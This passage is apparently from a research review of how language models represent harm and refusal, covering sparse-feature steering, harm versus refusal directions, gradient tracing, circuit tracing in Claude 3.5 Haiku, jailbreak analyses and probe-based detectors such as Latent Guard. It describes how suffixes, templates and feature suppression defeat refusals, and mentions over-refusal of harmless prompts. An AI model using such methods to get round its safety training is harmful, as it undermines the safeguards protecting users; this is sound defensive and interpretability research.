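The method adapted from O'Brien and colleagues reduced harmful answers by 25 points but didn't increase refusals. Much of its apparent benefit came from broken output. Intervening on random features barely changed the results, so intervening on the SAE wasn't enough by itself to make the model safer.

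Suppressing the harm features alone mostly replaced harmful answers with safe ones that weren't refusals. Strengthening the refusal features alone produced more refusals but still left many harmful answers. Combining the two also worked best on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. These results support treating the two sets of features as separate ways to control the model, but they don't show how a chat model normally refuses, because the base model refused only 3.7% of the requests before its features were changed.

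General ability fell moderately, from 50.0% to 45.4% on a harder version of MMLU and from 40.0% to 35.1% on a graduate-level science test. The measured side effect on prompts unrelated to safety was larger, at 26.4%. On a harmless prompt, the search for features that support the model's answer may select features the model needs to answer well. The researchers therefore added a gate that applies the intervention only when a prompt's features resemble those of harmful prompts. With the gate, the side effect fell to 0.1% and the rate of harmful answers was 26.7%.

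### What a causal claim needs

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that steering along random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and that steering with sparse features that have harmless meanings had a comparable effect. Sparse features therefore need to be compared with random vectors of equal length, just as refusal directions do.

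When an intervention changes a group of features, random control vectors should match the length of the total change to the activation, because two groups with the same number of features can change the activation by very different amounts. Researchers need several random vectors, since any one may be unusually harmless or disruptive. They should also compare the chosen features with unrelated features that are active on the same prompts. Most features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given token, so zeroing a random selection may do nothing and make almost any other intervention seem specific by comparison.

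As with refusal directions, researchers need to both amplify and suppress sparse features. O'Brien and colleagues showed that amplifying their feature causes refusals, but the model may not depend on that feature for ordinary refusals. Prakash and colleagues showed that removing their groups of features stops refusals, although a group that doesn't represent refusal could still be needed to process the prompt coherently.

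### Refusal features and wording features

Even a feature with a specific causal effect on refusals may affect only their wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied models that either decline questions they can't answer or invent an answer. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly always began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei used an SAE to find a feature that was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. Its direction raised the probability of "as", the first word of that phrase.

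Kazei then added this direction once, near the end of the network, to the activation of the last token before the answer. This changed the first word to a refusal opening on all 30 questions tested, which the model had previously answered wrongly, but only about a third of the answers became refusals. In the others, the model started with a phrase like "As of 2024" and still gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with a refusal opening, without changing its activations, also led to refusals about a third of the time. So the feature seems to act through the opening word, although 30 questions are too few to show that the two rates are equal.

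Another feature, related to apologies, was active on 97% of the refusals, but strengthening it didn't make the model apologise. A feature can therefore mark refusal almost perfectly and still have little influence on how the answer begins. Kazei cautions that the SAE explained only half of the variance in these activations, so the identity of individual features is uncertain.

In the Qwen controls, random directions of the same length had little effect as long as the push was no longer than the activation itself. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei tested a direction from a linear probe. Pushes along it in this range turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals. Two random directions did so for 3% to 20%, so random changes can evidently create refusals as well as remove them.

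Kazei didn't test whether this mechanism also applies to harmful requests, but several methods for finding refusal features could favour those tied to wording. O'Brien and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, took candidate features from the tokens of a written refusal. Prakash and colleagues kept features that changed the probability of "I". *REINS* takes its refusal features from refusal answers and strengthens them only at the start of the response.

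Scoring the whole answer doesn't show whether a feature affects more than refusal wording. A model that starts with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, and one that starts differently may go on to help, so a feature that affects only the opening can still change how much harmful help the model gives. There is some evidence that the feature O'Brien and colleagues found affects more than wording, because it came from an early layer and amplifying it impaired answers that contained no refusal. CC-Delta's features are also less likely to concern refusal wording, because Assogba and colleagues measured them on the request, before the answer begins.

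Kazei's control suggests a more direct test for harmful requests. Researchers could give the steered and unsteered models the same neutral opening words, then compare what each writes next. If steering still changes whether the model refuses, the feature must affect more than the opening.

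## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could refuse harmful requests without a separate representation of harm, because safety training could link certain kinds of text directly to "I'm sorry". A model could also compute whether a request is harmful and use the result to decide whether to refuse. In that case, a model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Several studies have found signals for harm and refusal that are at least partly separate. How separate they look depends on the model, and on the layer and token that researchers examine.

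### Activations at two tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last post-instruction token, which comes immediately before the answer. Attention gives both tokens access to the whole request. The experiments used Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Zhao and colleagues first removed the post-instruction tokens, so that the model had to start its answer straight after the request. The refusal rate on AdvBench requests, measured by phrase matching, fell from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The researchers infer that the refusal signal may not form until the model reaches these tokens.

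This is weak evidence by itself, because models are trained on chats that include the post-instruction tokens, so a prompt without them is unfamiliar. Yeo and colleagues saw a similar drop in their own models and attributed it to the unfamiliar input. But they also found that refusal features are most active on these tokens and much weaker without them. Phrase matching may also exaggerate the drop. For example, Zhao and colleagues print an answer to a request for a tutorial on manipulating people that begins as a lesson about magic tricks.

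For a better test, they computed two average activations at each layer and token, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other prompts by which average they resembled more:

s = cos(x, refused harmful average) − cos(x, answered harmless average)

The two averages differ in both harm and refusal, so finding out which one the score reflects requires prompts that the model handles incorrectly. Suppose a model answers a request for a fake invoice. At the last token of the request, the activation has a similarity of 0.8 with the refused harmful average and 0.6 with the answered harmless average, so s is 0.2. At the last post-instruction token, the similarities are 0.5 and 0.7, so s is −0.2. The request therefore groups with harmful requests at the first of these tokens and with answered requests at the second.

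Zhao and colleagues found this pattern, on average, in all three models. Conversely, harmless requests that the models refused grouped with other harmless requests at the end of the request and with refused requests just before the answer. The grouping by refusal began in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later ones in Llama-2. They also tested the neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model only at the last token of the request.

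The choice of prompts weakens this result. The models refuse almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues needed SORRY-Bench to find enough harmful requests that the models answered. The refused harmless requests all came from XSTest. The appendix also suggests that, when analysing the last token of the request, they counted a request as answered if the model complied with the post-instruction tokens removed. This would add many more AdvBench requests, so the two tokens would be tested on different sets of prompts, and some of the AdvBench requests might resemble the harmful average because of AdvBench's style.

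*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that, in a replication of Arditi and colleagues' method, over-refused prompts overlapped with prompts that the model answered. This fits less well with Zhao and colleagues' results, which would place over-refused prompts with the refused ones, at least just before the answer.

### The reply inversion task

Clusters can't show whether a model uses the information that separates them, so Zhao and colleagues tested this with steering. They computed a difference in means at each of the two tokens. They called the one from the end of the request the harmfulness direction, and the one from the last post-instruction token the refusal direction. Both come mostly from harmful requests that the models refused and harmless ones that they answered, so the directions differ mainly in the token at which they were computed. An independent test was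 therefore needed to check whether one represents harmfulness and the other refusal.

Adding either direction to harmless requests can make a model refuse. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer led to refusals 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2. This experiment doesn't show that the models represent harm and refusal separately, because a weaker copy of the refusal direction would have given the same results.

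In the reply inversion task, the researchers add a question after the request, asking the model whether the request could cause harm and instructing it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and wording, so a model that recognises harm should give the agreeable reply. The table shows the typical result for a harmless request.

| Steering | Request alone | Request followed by the question |
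|---|---|---|
| None | the model answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction added | the model often refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction added | the model refuses | "No" |

On harmful requests, the unsteered model replied "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. Results were similar in Qwen2 and Llama-3 and with other wordings of the question.

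These opposite effects are stronger evidence than the clusters. Separate clusters could appear if the model had one mixed signal that looked different at different tokens, or if the groups of prompts differed in style. But if both directions amplified the same signal, they should push the reply to the question the same way, as they do for an ordinary request. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, because adding the harmfulness direction moves the reply towards "Certainly" and subtracting it moves the reply towards "No".

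However, the two directions were not added to the same tokens. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, so that it would affect the model's reading of the request and not its reply. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including the question and the post-instruction tokens. This may partly explain the different results.

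The reply also has to measure both harm and refusal. On harmless requests, subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", which suggests that this direction affects the choice between agreeable and negative words. If adding it also made the request seem more harmful to the model, a strong push towards "No" could hide that. The task therefore shows that the harmfulness direction has an effect the refusal direction lacks, but not that the refusal direction doesn't affect the assessment of harm.

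Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran the inversion test on newer models. The harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama-3.1 8B. In a second test, with vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control, it reversed no Llama replies and instead pushed them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

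### How far apart the directions are

In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues report that activations from new refused requests have an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while those from answered requests average −0.14.

The directions may differ partly because they were measured at different tokens, since even a single concept could have different directions at different positions. In Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness direction from the request had a similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction from a later token. When both came from the end of the request, the similarity was 0.977 after rescaling the coordinates. This high value is also weak evidence that harm and refusal are the same thing, because the two directions at that token use overlapping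 groups of prompts. Without an intervention, neither similarity is much help in deciding whether the model represents harm and refusal separately.

The similarity between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) measured it across all layers of Llama-3.1 8B and found the two directions close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Studies that examine only the middle or only the late layers could therefore disagree about whether harm and refusal share a direction.

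The harmfulness direction also varies more by topic than the refusal direction does. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions separately for each category of CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by type of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found that the refusal directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly identical.

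Steering confirmed that these differences matter. Zhao and colleagues ran the inversion task on requests involving hate or violence and subtracted a harmfulness direction. The direction from the same category changed all the replies to "No" at the best layer. The direction for political campaigning changed only 32% of them, and the average over all categories changed 52%. Oddly, the direction for adult content also changed 100%. So the model seems to have several related harm signals, and a single "harm direction" computed from a mixture of topics may work poorly on any one of them.

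### From harm features to refusal features

If a model uses a harm signal to decide whether to refuse, weakening that signal should weaken the refusal signal that follows. Yeo and colleagues tested this with sparse features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven CatQA categories whose requests the models refused more than 80% of the time, they used their combined ranking rule to find features that matter for refusal.

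Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the lists for all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues call these refusal features and treat the remaining features in each list as harm features. Reversing the refusal features led to harmful answers more often than reversing the harm features, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request. In Llama, reversing the harm features alone had little effect.

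A feature's label therefore depends on how many categories it appears in. But a feature that responded to harm of any kind would also appear in every category, so it would count as a refusal feature under this rule. The two groups are also similarly aligned with the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 for the harm features and 0.23 for the refusal features.

To measure the link between the groups, Yeo and colleagues multiplied the strengths of the harm features by a negative number and calculated how much the refusal features fell:

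suppression rate = (R before − R after) / R before

R is the activity of the refusal features on the post-instruction tokens, where that activity peaks. If R falls from 20 to 10.4, the suppression rate is 9.6/20, or 0.48. The study also measured the fall in the probability that the answer starts with "I".

| Model | Suppression by harm features | Suppression by random features | Fall in P("I"), harm features | Fall in P("I"), random features |
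|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm features, which helps make up for the many random features that are inactive on a given prompt. Even so, disturbing these unrelated features did not weaken refusal as much as disturbing the harm features did.

The control still doesn't match the total change to the activations. In Llama, changing random features lowered the refusal features by about a fifth, so not all of the 0.51 is specific to harm. Yeo and colleagues had also chosen the harm features for their alignment with the refusal direction and their estimated effect on the refusal token, which gave these features an advantage over random ones. Active features that concern the topic of the request but not its harmfulness would be a more demanding control. A negative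 multiplier also does more than switch a feature off, so the experiment doesn't show that half of the refusal signal would disappear if the harm features were only switched off.

### Tracing refusal backwards with gradients

Yeo and colleagues started with features that they had already linked to refusal. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, instead asked which features early in the model would strengthen the refusal direction later on. In Gemma 2 2B, they measured how far the last token's activation at layer 15 lies along the refusal direction r̂, and calculated the gradient of this value with respect to the activations at layer 5:

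p = r̂·x (layer 15)

g = ∂p/∂x (layer 5)

score of feature j = g·vⱼ, summed over the tokens of the prompt

The gradient g gives the direction in which changing an early activation raises p fastest, and the score measures how well a feature's direction vⱼ matches it. For a single token with g = (0.2, −0.1) and vⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, so adding ten units of the feature should raise p by about 0.4. Unlike in attribution patching, the score does not include how active the feature is on the prompt, so an inactive feature can rank first.

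The researchers wrote three harmless prompts that they expected to be near the boundary between answering and refusing, and Gemma answered all three. They then added the top-ranked features one at a time, only on the prompt tokens and usually at about each feature's highest recorded strength. With these additions, Gemma refused for reasons that matched the added feature.

| Request | Added feature | Gemma's stated reason |
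|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | sexual content | it must not generate sexually explicit content |
| A lab experiment with a new bacterium | infectious disease | the pathogen could be dangerous |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | scams | it will not explain how to scam people |

In the hugging example, randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on p. The features with the most negative scores were about social gestures, greetings and farewells, all of which make a hug seem friendly.

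The model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than the effect on p, because a model that has begun to refuse may write whatever justification fits. The effect on p shows that early features for particular dangers can trigger the later refusal direction, but not that they normally do, since the model had answered these prompts before steering. Lee and colleagues suspect the method would work less well on requests the model already refuses, where the refusal signal may be too close to its maximum for the gradient to be informative. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote only three prompts, for what began as a two-week project.

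### A refusal in a production model

Anthropic's interpretability team has traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their method, circuit tracing, approximates the model's MLPs with transcoders. For a single prompt, it builds an attribution graph, a network showing how much each active feature contributes to later features and to a chosen output token. To study a refusal, the team traces back from the "I" that begins it. Whatever the transcoders fail to capture appears in the graph as error nodes, which have no interpretation.

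Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe several such graphs in *Circuits Updates*. When someone asks directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and weapons activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which promote the "I". The team had also studied a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in a puzzle and gets a partial answer. The evidence suggested that the model could register that the topic was a bomb without registering that the user wanted to make one, and that it began to refuse only after it registered this intent. The jailbreak therefore worked by interfering with the recognition of harm.

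Chen and Lindsey then examined a cruder disguise, spelling the word letter by letter. The model refused, and they expected the same cause as in the direct request, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. If the model wasn't using the verb, it should still refuse when "make" was replaced with "detect". It did, and it replied as though the user had asked about creating explosives.

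The bomb feature can't explain this refusal by itself, because it is more active on a plainly worded question about detecting a bomb, which the model answers. When Chen and Lindsey tried to trace the harmful-request features further back, they reached mostly error nodes. They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks from the model's training, but found no direct evidence of this.

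So a model can refuse a harmful request even when its refusal doesn't depend on what makes the request harmful. Testing only the harmful version of the prompt would not have revealed this, because the model's answer looked correct. The result comes from a handful of prompts, and the team asks readers to treat the update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Chen and Lindsey also warn that some features seemed to be about making bombs only because the example texts were too narrow. One such feature also activated on usernames and code that contained the word "bomb".

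### What chat training adds

Base models may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even though they don't reliably refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate the two in base models. In the chat versions, the MLPs added more refusal-supporting signal to the residual stream, and did so more selectively on harmful prompts. The paper proposes that early attention makes harm easier to detect and the MLPs write the refusal signal.

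Reblitz-Richardson compared the base and chat versions of OLMo-3 7B. The chat model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with the direction that the same prompts produced in the base model. That is about twice the similarity expected from a matched random comparison, so chat training seems to create most of the refusal signal.

To test what information refusal relies on in OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 closely matched pairs. Swapping only the part that represents moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the rest of the moral content seemed to add nothing. These results suggest that refusal relies on a narrow harm signal and on information outside the moral content, even though the model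 represents much more about right and wrong.

The confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, so the sample was too small to establish that difference. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, which makes it an awkward model for studying refusal. In Llama-3.1 8B, the same kind of swap at one layer reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for the harm direction alone. Llama's refusals therefore appear to depend on broader moral content. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive.

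### When a jailbreak works

A successful jailbreak can test whether harm and refusal are separate signals, because the request is still harmful but the model no longer refuses. If they were a single signal, a jailbreak could succeed only by lowering it. Zhao and colleagues examined three types of jailbreak prompt: suffixes found by computer search, persuasive rewordings, and templates that surround the request with other text. For each prompt, they averaged the score s over all layers, measuring harm at the end of the request and refusal just before the answer.

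They report that suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score stayed high in some cases. Persuasion sometimes made the harm score negative too. They then built a detector, Latent Guard, which labels a request harmful if its harm score is positive. The table shows how many of the harmful requests that the model answered were still caught by Latent Guard, a rough measure of how often the harm signal remained.

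| Requests the model answered | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a searched suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| With persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Inside a template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Plainly worded | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

These figures support the separation most strongly for suffixes. For templates, the result depends on the model. When Llama-3 and Qwen2 answered plainly worded harmful requests, the harm score was on the harmless side more than 40% of the time, so many of these failures may begin with weak recognition of harm.

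A negative score can also mean that the harmful average used for comparison covers too few kinds of harm. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version of the detector caught 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After the researchers added a few examples from that dataset to the average, the detector caught 83% to 95%.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests and found that the harm score on new requests hardly changed. It seems that a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still recognise them as harmful. However, a direction computed after fine-tuning could still make the model refuse harmless requests, so the fine-tuning hadn't erased the refusal signal either.

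The harm signal persists in jailbreaks spread over several messages and in requests that a model carries out by calling an external tool. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that directions from the end of the request separated harmful from harmless conversations better, in most settings, than directions from the post-instruction tokens. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a harm direction computed from ordinary conversations ranked a harmful tool request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model (chance is 50%). Like a probe's accuracy, both results show only that the information is available.

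### Matched prompts in Gemma and Llama

Jailbreak prompts differ from plain requests in length, style and topic, so Yeo and colleagues compared each disguised request with a plain version of itself. They took disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, about 70% of which got harmful answers from each model, and had GPT-4o reword them to make the harm explicit. Gemma refused 38% of the reworded requests and Llama 42%, and the analysis kept only those. For each pair, they measured the relative fall in feature activity:

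relative fall = (A plain − A disguised) / A plain

If the refusal features have a total activity of 10 on the plain request and 2.7 on the disguised one, the relative fall is 0.73.

| Model | Outcome of the jailbreak | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | worked | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | failed | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | worked | 0.40 | 0.10 |
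| Llama 3.1 8B | failed | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, the activity of the refusal features fell about four times as far when the jailbreak worked as when it failed. This mainly checks that the features are labelled correctly, because every successful pair combined a refused request with an answered one, so features that track refusal had to fall. The harm features are more informative. In Llama they hardly changed even when the jailbreak worked, so the model's activations still represented the request as harmful while it was answering. In Gemma they lost half their activity.

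Yeo and colleagues offer two explanations for Gemma's larger fall. Disguised prompts often replace harmful verbs with milder ones, and sparse features tend to respond to particular words, so a feature for hacking may not activate on a polite phrase that means the same thing. GPT-4o's rewording could exaggerate this effect. In one printed pair, its plain version contains "unauthorized" and "illicit", which are not in the disguised request, so it may activate more harm features than a typical plain request would.

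They also found that most of Gemma's fall occurred on the final chat tokens, where refusal features are most active. Some of its harm features may therefore influence refusal directly, or may be refusal features that not all the categories shared. This would explain why Gemma's category-specific features were better than Llama's at changing refusal. If so, the figure of 0.49 combines a loss of harm recognition with a loss of refusal, and separating the two would require measuring the features only on the words of the request.

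In Gemma's failed jailbreaks, the harm features fell further than the refusal features and the model still refused, which suggests that the two groups aren't simply the same. The models also differ in size, and their SAEs differ in dictionary size and in how they enforce sparsity. With only one model of each kind, we can't tell which of these differences matters.

Tests with suffixes avoid the problem of changed wording because they add text after the harmful request and leave the request itself unchanged. Yeo and colleagues used suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire. These lowered the refusal features by 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama, while suppressing the harm features instead lowered them by 0.50 in Gemma and 0.49 in Llama. In one Gemma example, the researchers added the suffix one token at a time and also suppressed the harm features. The more the suffix had already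 lowered the refusal features, the less difference the suppression made. The suffix may therefore interrupt the same route from harm to refusal, although the refusal features may also have been too low already to fall much further.

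## Detecting harmful intent with probes and sparse features

When a jailbreak stops a model from refusing, the model's activations often still contain a signal that the request is harmful. A classifier that uses this signal could catch harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind, called Latent Guard. Studies conflict on whether such a classifier should use whole activations or a few sparse features, partly because they label harmful requests differently when a jailbreak has succeeded.

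### What a detector measures

Like any probe, a successful detector shows that the activations contain readable information about harm, but not that the model uses it. That is enough for a company that only wants to flag harmful requests, but learning how refusal works also requires intervening on the model.

Detectors give each prompt a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a prompt counts as harmful. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", evaluates the scores without a threshold:

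AUROC = P(a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one)

Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable detector. If new harmful prompts score 0.99 and 0.95 and new harmless ones score 0.8 and 0.7, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 chosen on older data would flag all four. Harmful requests are also rare in real traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the detector flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful prompt. This can happen even when the AUROC is above 0.99.

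A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only k sparse features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, select the features with the largest absolute difference in mean activation between the two classes, |dⱼ|, and then fit a classifier to their strengths:

P(harmful) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b)

The function σ converts the total into a probability. When k is 1, the probe is equivalent to a threshold on one feature. A dense probe on the same model uses thousands of coordinates, so it can fit more complicated patterns, including accidental ones.

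### Google DeepMind's comparison

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an informal report on whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so they looked for a practical task where good features should help. They expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the training sets.

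The probes were trained on HarmBench requests and Alpaca instructions, after formatting differences that a probe could have exploited were removed. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, as well as jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

| | Training | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless prompts | Alpaca | over-refusal prompts and an internal chat dataset |
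| Jailbreaks | three role-play prompts and a searched suffix | two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless tasks built around harmful text | counting its words; ignoring it in a list of instructions | repeating it in capitals; finding synonyms for its key words |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The validation set had another 1,014 examples. The harmless tasks make the test harder because a request to count the words in a harmful instruction contains all of the harmful vocabulary but doesn't ask for harmful help. The jailbreaks add text that makes a harmful request look more acceptable. When jailbreaks of different strengths were available, Smith and colleagues put the weaker ones in the training set to make generalisation harder. They labelled a harmful request "harmful" even if the jailbreak got the model to answer it.

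The researchers probed Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, where the results were most reliable. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt generally worked best, but reading only the token that closes the user's turn did about as well. They suggest that the model collects information about the request at this token. Zhao and colleagues found that activations grouped by harm at the token just before it, the last token of the request.

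The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A probe on the best single feature couldn't fit even the training data. With five or more features, sparse probes came close to the dense probe on in-distribution data but did distinctly worse on the OOD data. This held whether the features were chosen by difference in means or by a regression that penalises large weights.

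The team suspected that the SAEs underperformed because they were trained on ordinary text rather than the model's own chats. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Retraining from scratch on chats, resetting some of the features and adding the probe's own prompts to the training data made no clear further difference.

In another comparison, the researchers removed the limit on the number of features. They trained one dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation and another on the original activation. The probe on the reconstruction scored at most 0.0024 lower on familiar data, but on OOD data it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with an SAE trained on chats. If these are differences in AUROC, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction ranked about one OOD pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the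 probe on the raw activations. So part of the information that generalises best was in the SAE's error term, which no sparse probe could use.

The near-perfect dense result warrants some caution. The OOD set had only two new jailbreak prompts, which may have been fairly similar to the four used to train the probes. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that they used sparse features to find and remove accidental differences in the data, such as question marks that appeared only in Alpaca. Without that cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have learned some of these differences and transferred less well.

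### What the failure says about sparse features

To explain the result, the researchers distinguish three things a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears with enough data. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original datasets but fails elsewhere, so a validation set from the same source doesn't expose it. The true signal holds in both the original datasets and new ones. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on the validation data, so noise can't explain the difference on the OOD set. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or had less access to the true signal.

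One possible reason is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts such as danger and violence, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to describe it. Harmful intent may also be a fuzzy category that depends on the labellers' values, although a linear probe would then be unlikely to generalise as well as it does. Alternatively, the model may contain the right concepts, but the SAE may have learned them imperfectly or missed some of their directions. Finally, an SAE can represent a spurious difference just as clearly as a real one, so restricting the number of features doesn't make a probe more likely to use the real one. Smith and colleagues guess that a mixture of these is responsible.

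The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. In his view, an SAE could break every activation into understandable features with nothing missing, and sparse probes might still generalise no better than dense ones. He thinks the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. If they don't, that counts against this use of interpretability in general, not against SAEs specifically. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the feature descriptions and decide which features the probe may use.

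One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted slightly worse sparse probes, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. He added that the team also gave SAE research a lower priority because of several other disappointing results, including from attempts to remove knowledge from models.

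Marks is right about the probes with few features, because the experiment varies both sparsity and SAE quality, which are separate issues. His objection applies much less to the probe on reconstructions, which had no limit on the number of features and still did worse on out-of-distribution prompts. That result is evidence that these particular SAEs leave out something useful, though a gap of 0.04 to 0.05 is moderate.

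Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that people assign the labels, and a model's own concept might match them 98% of the time. A feature that faithfully represents the model's concept would then be slightly inaccurate at predicting the human labels. The reader suggested testing instead whether sparse features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. Yeo and colleagues came close to doing this with one test set, although they presented it as a test of classifying harmful requests.

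### The opposite result on WildJailbreak

Yeo and colleagues trained classifiers on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak. They tested the classifiers on new plainly worded harmful requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. Their dense probe used the whole activation from the layer that did best on validation data. Their sparse probe used only the refusal features they had found, seven in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B.

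The sparse probe was clearly more accurate, averaging 0.86 against 0.68 in Gemma and 0.75 against 0.51 in Llama. Taken at face value, this contradicts Smith and colleagues, whose sparse features had failed at the same kind of generalisation.

The accuracy figures depend on which label counted as correct for the disguised requests. These were harmful requests that succeeded as jailbreaks, but they apparently counted as harmless. Yeo and colleagues write that a dense probe able to isolate refusal should classify them as harmless, and they describe its failure to do so as overfitting to the harmful label. The scores of their random control also suggest this labelling. In Gemma the control scored 0 on the plain harmful requests and 1.0 on the disguised ones, and in Llama it scored 0.99 and 0.01. A probe that gives nearly every prompt the same label can produce such scores only if the two groups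 have opposite correct labels.

This labelling counts a dense probe as wrong when it correctly classifies a disguised request as harmful. The last column of the table gives the averages recalculated with the disguised requests labelled harmful, as Smith and colleagues would have labelled them.

| Model and probe | Plain requests classed as harmful | Disguised requests classed as harmless | Published average | Average with disguised requests labelled harmful |
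|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gemma, sparse | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Llama, dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Llama, sparse | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

In Llama, the conflict is entirely due to the labels. The dense probe classed 97% of the disguised requests as harmful, so by Smith and colleagues' standard it generalised almost perfectly from plain requests to jailbreaks, even though the published average of 0.51 looks like guessing.

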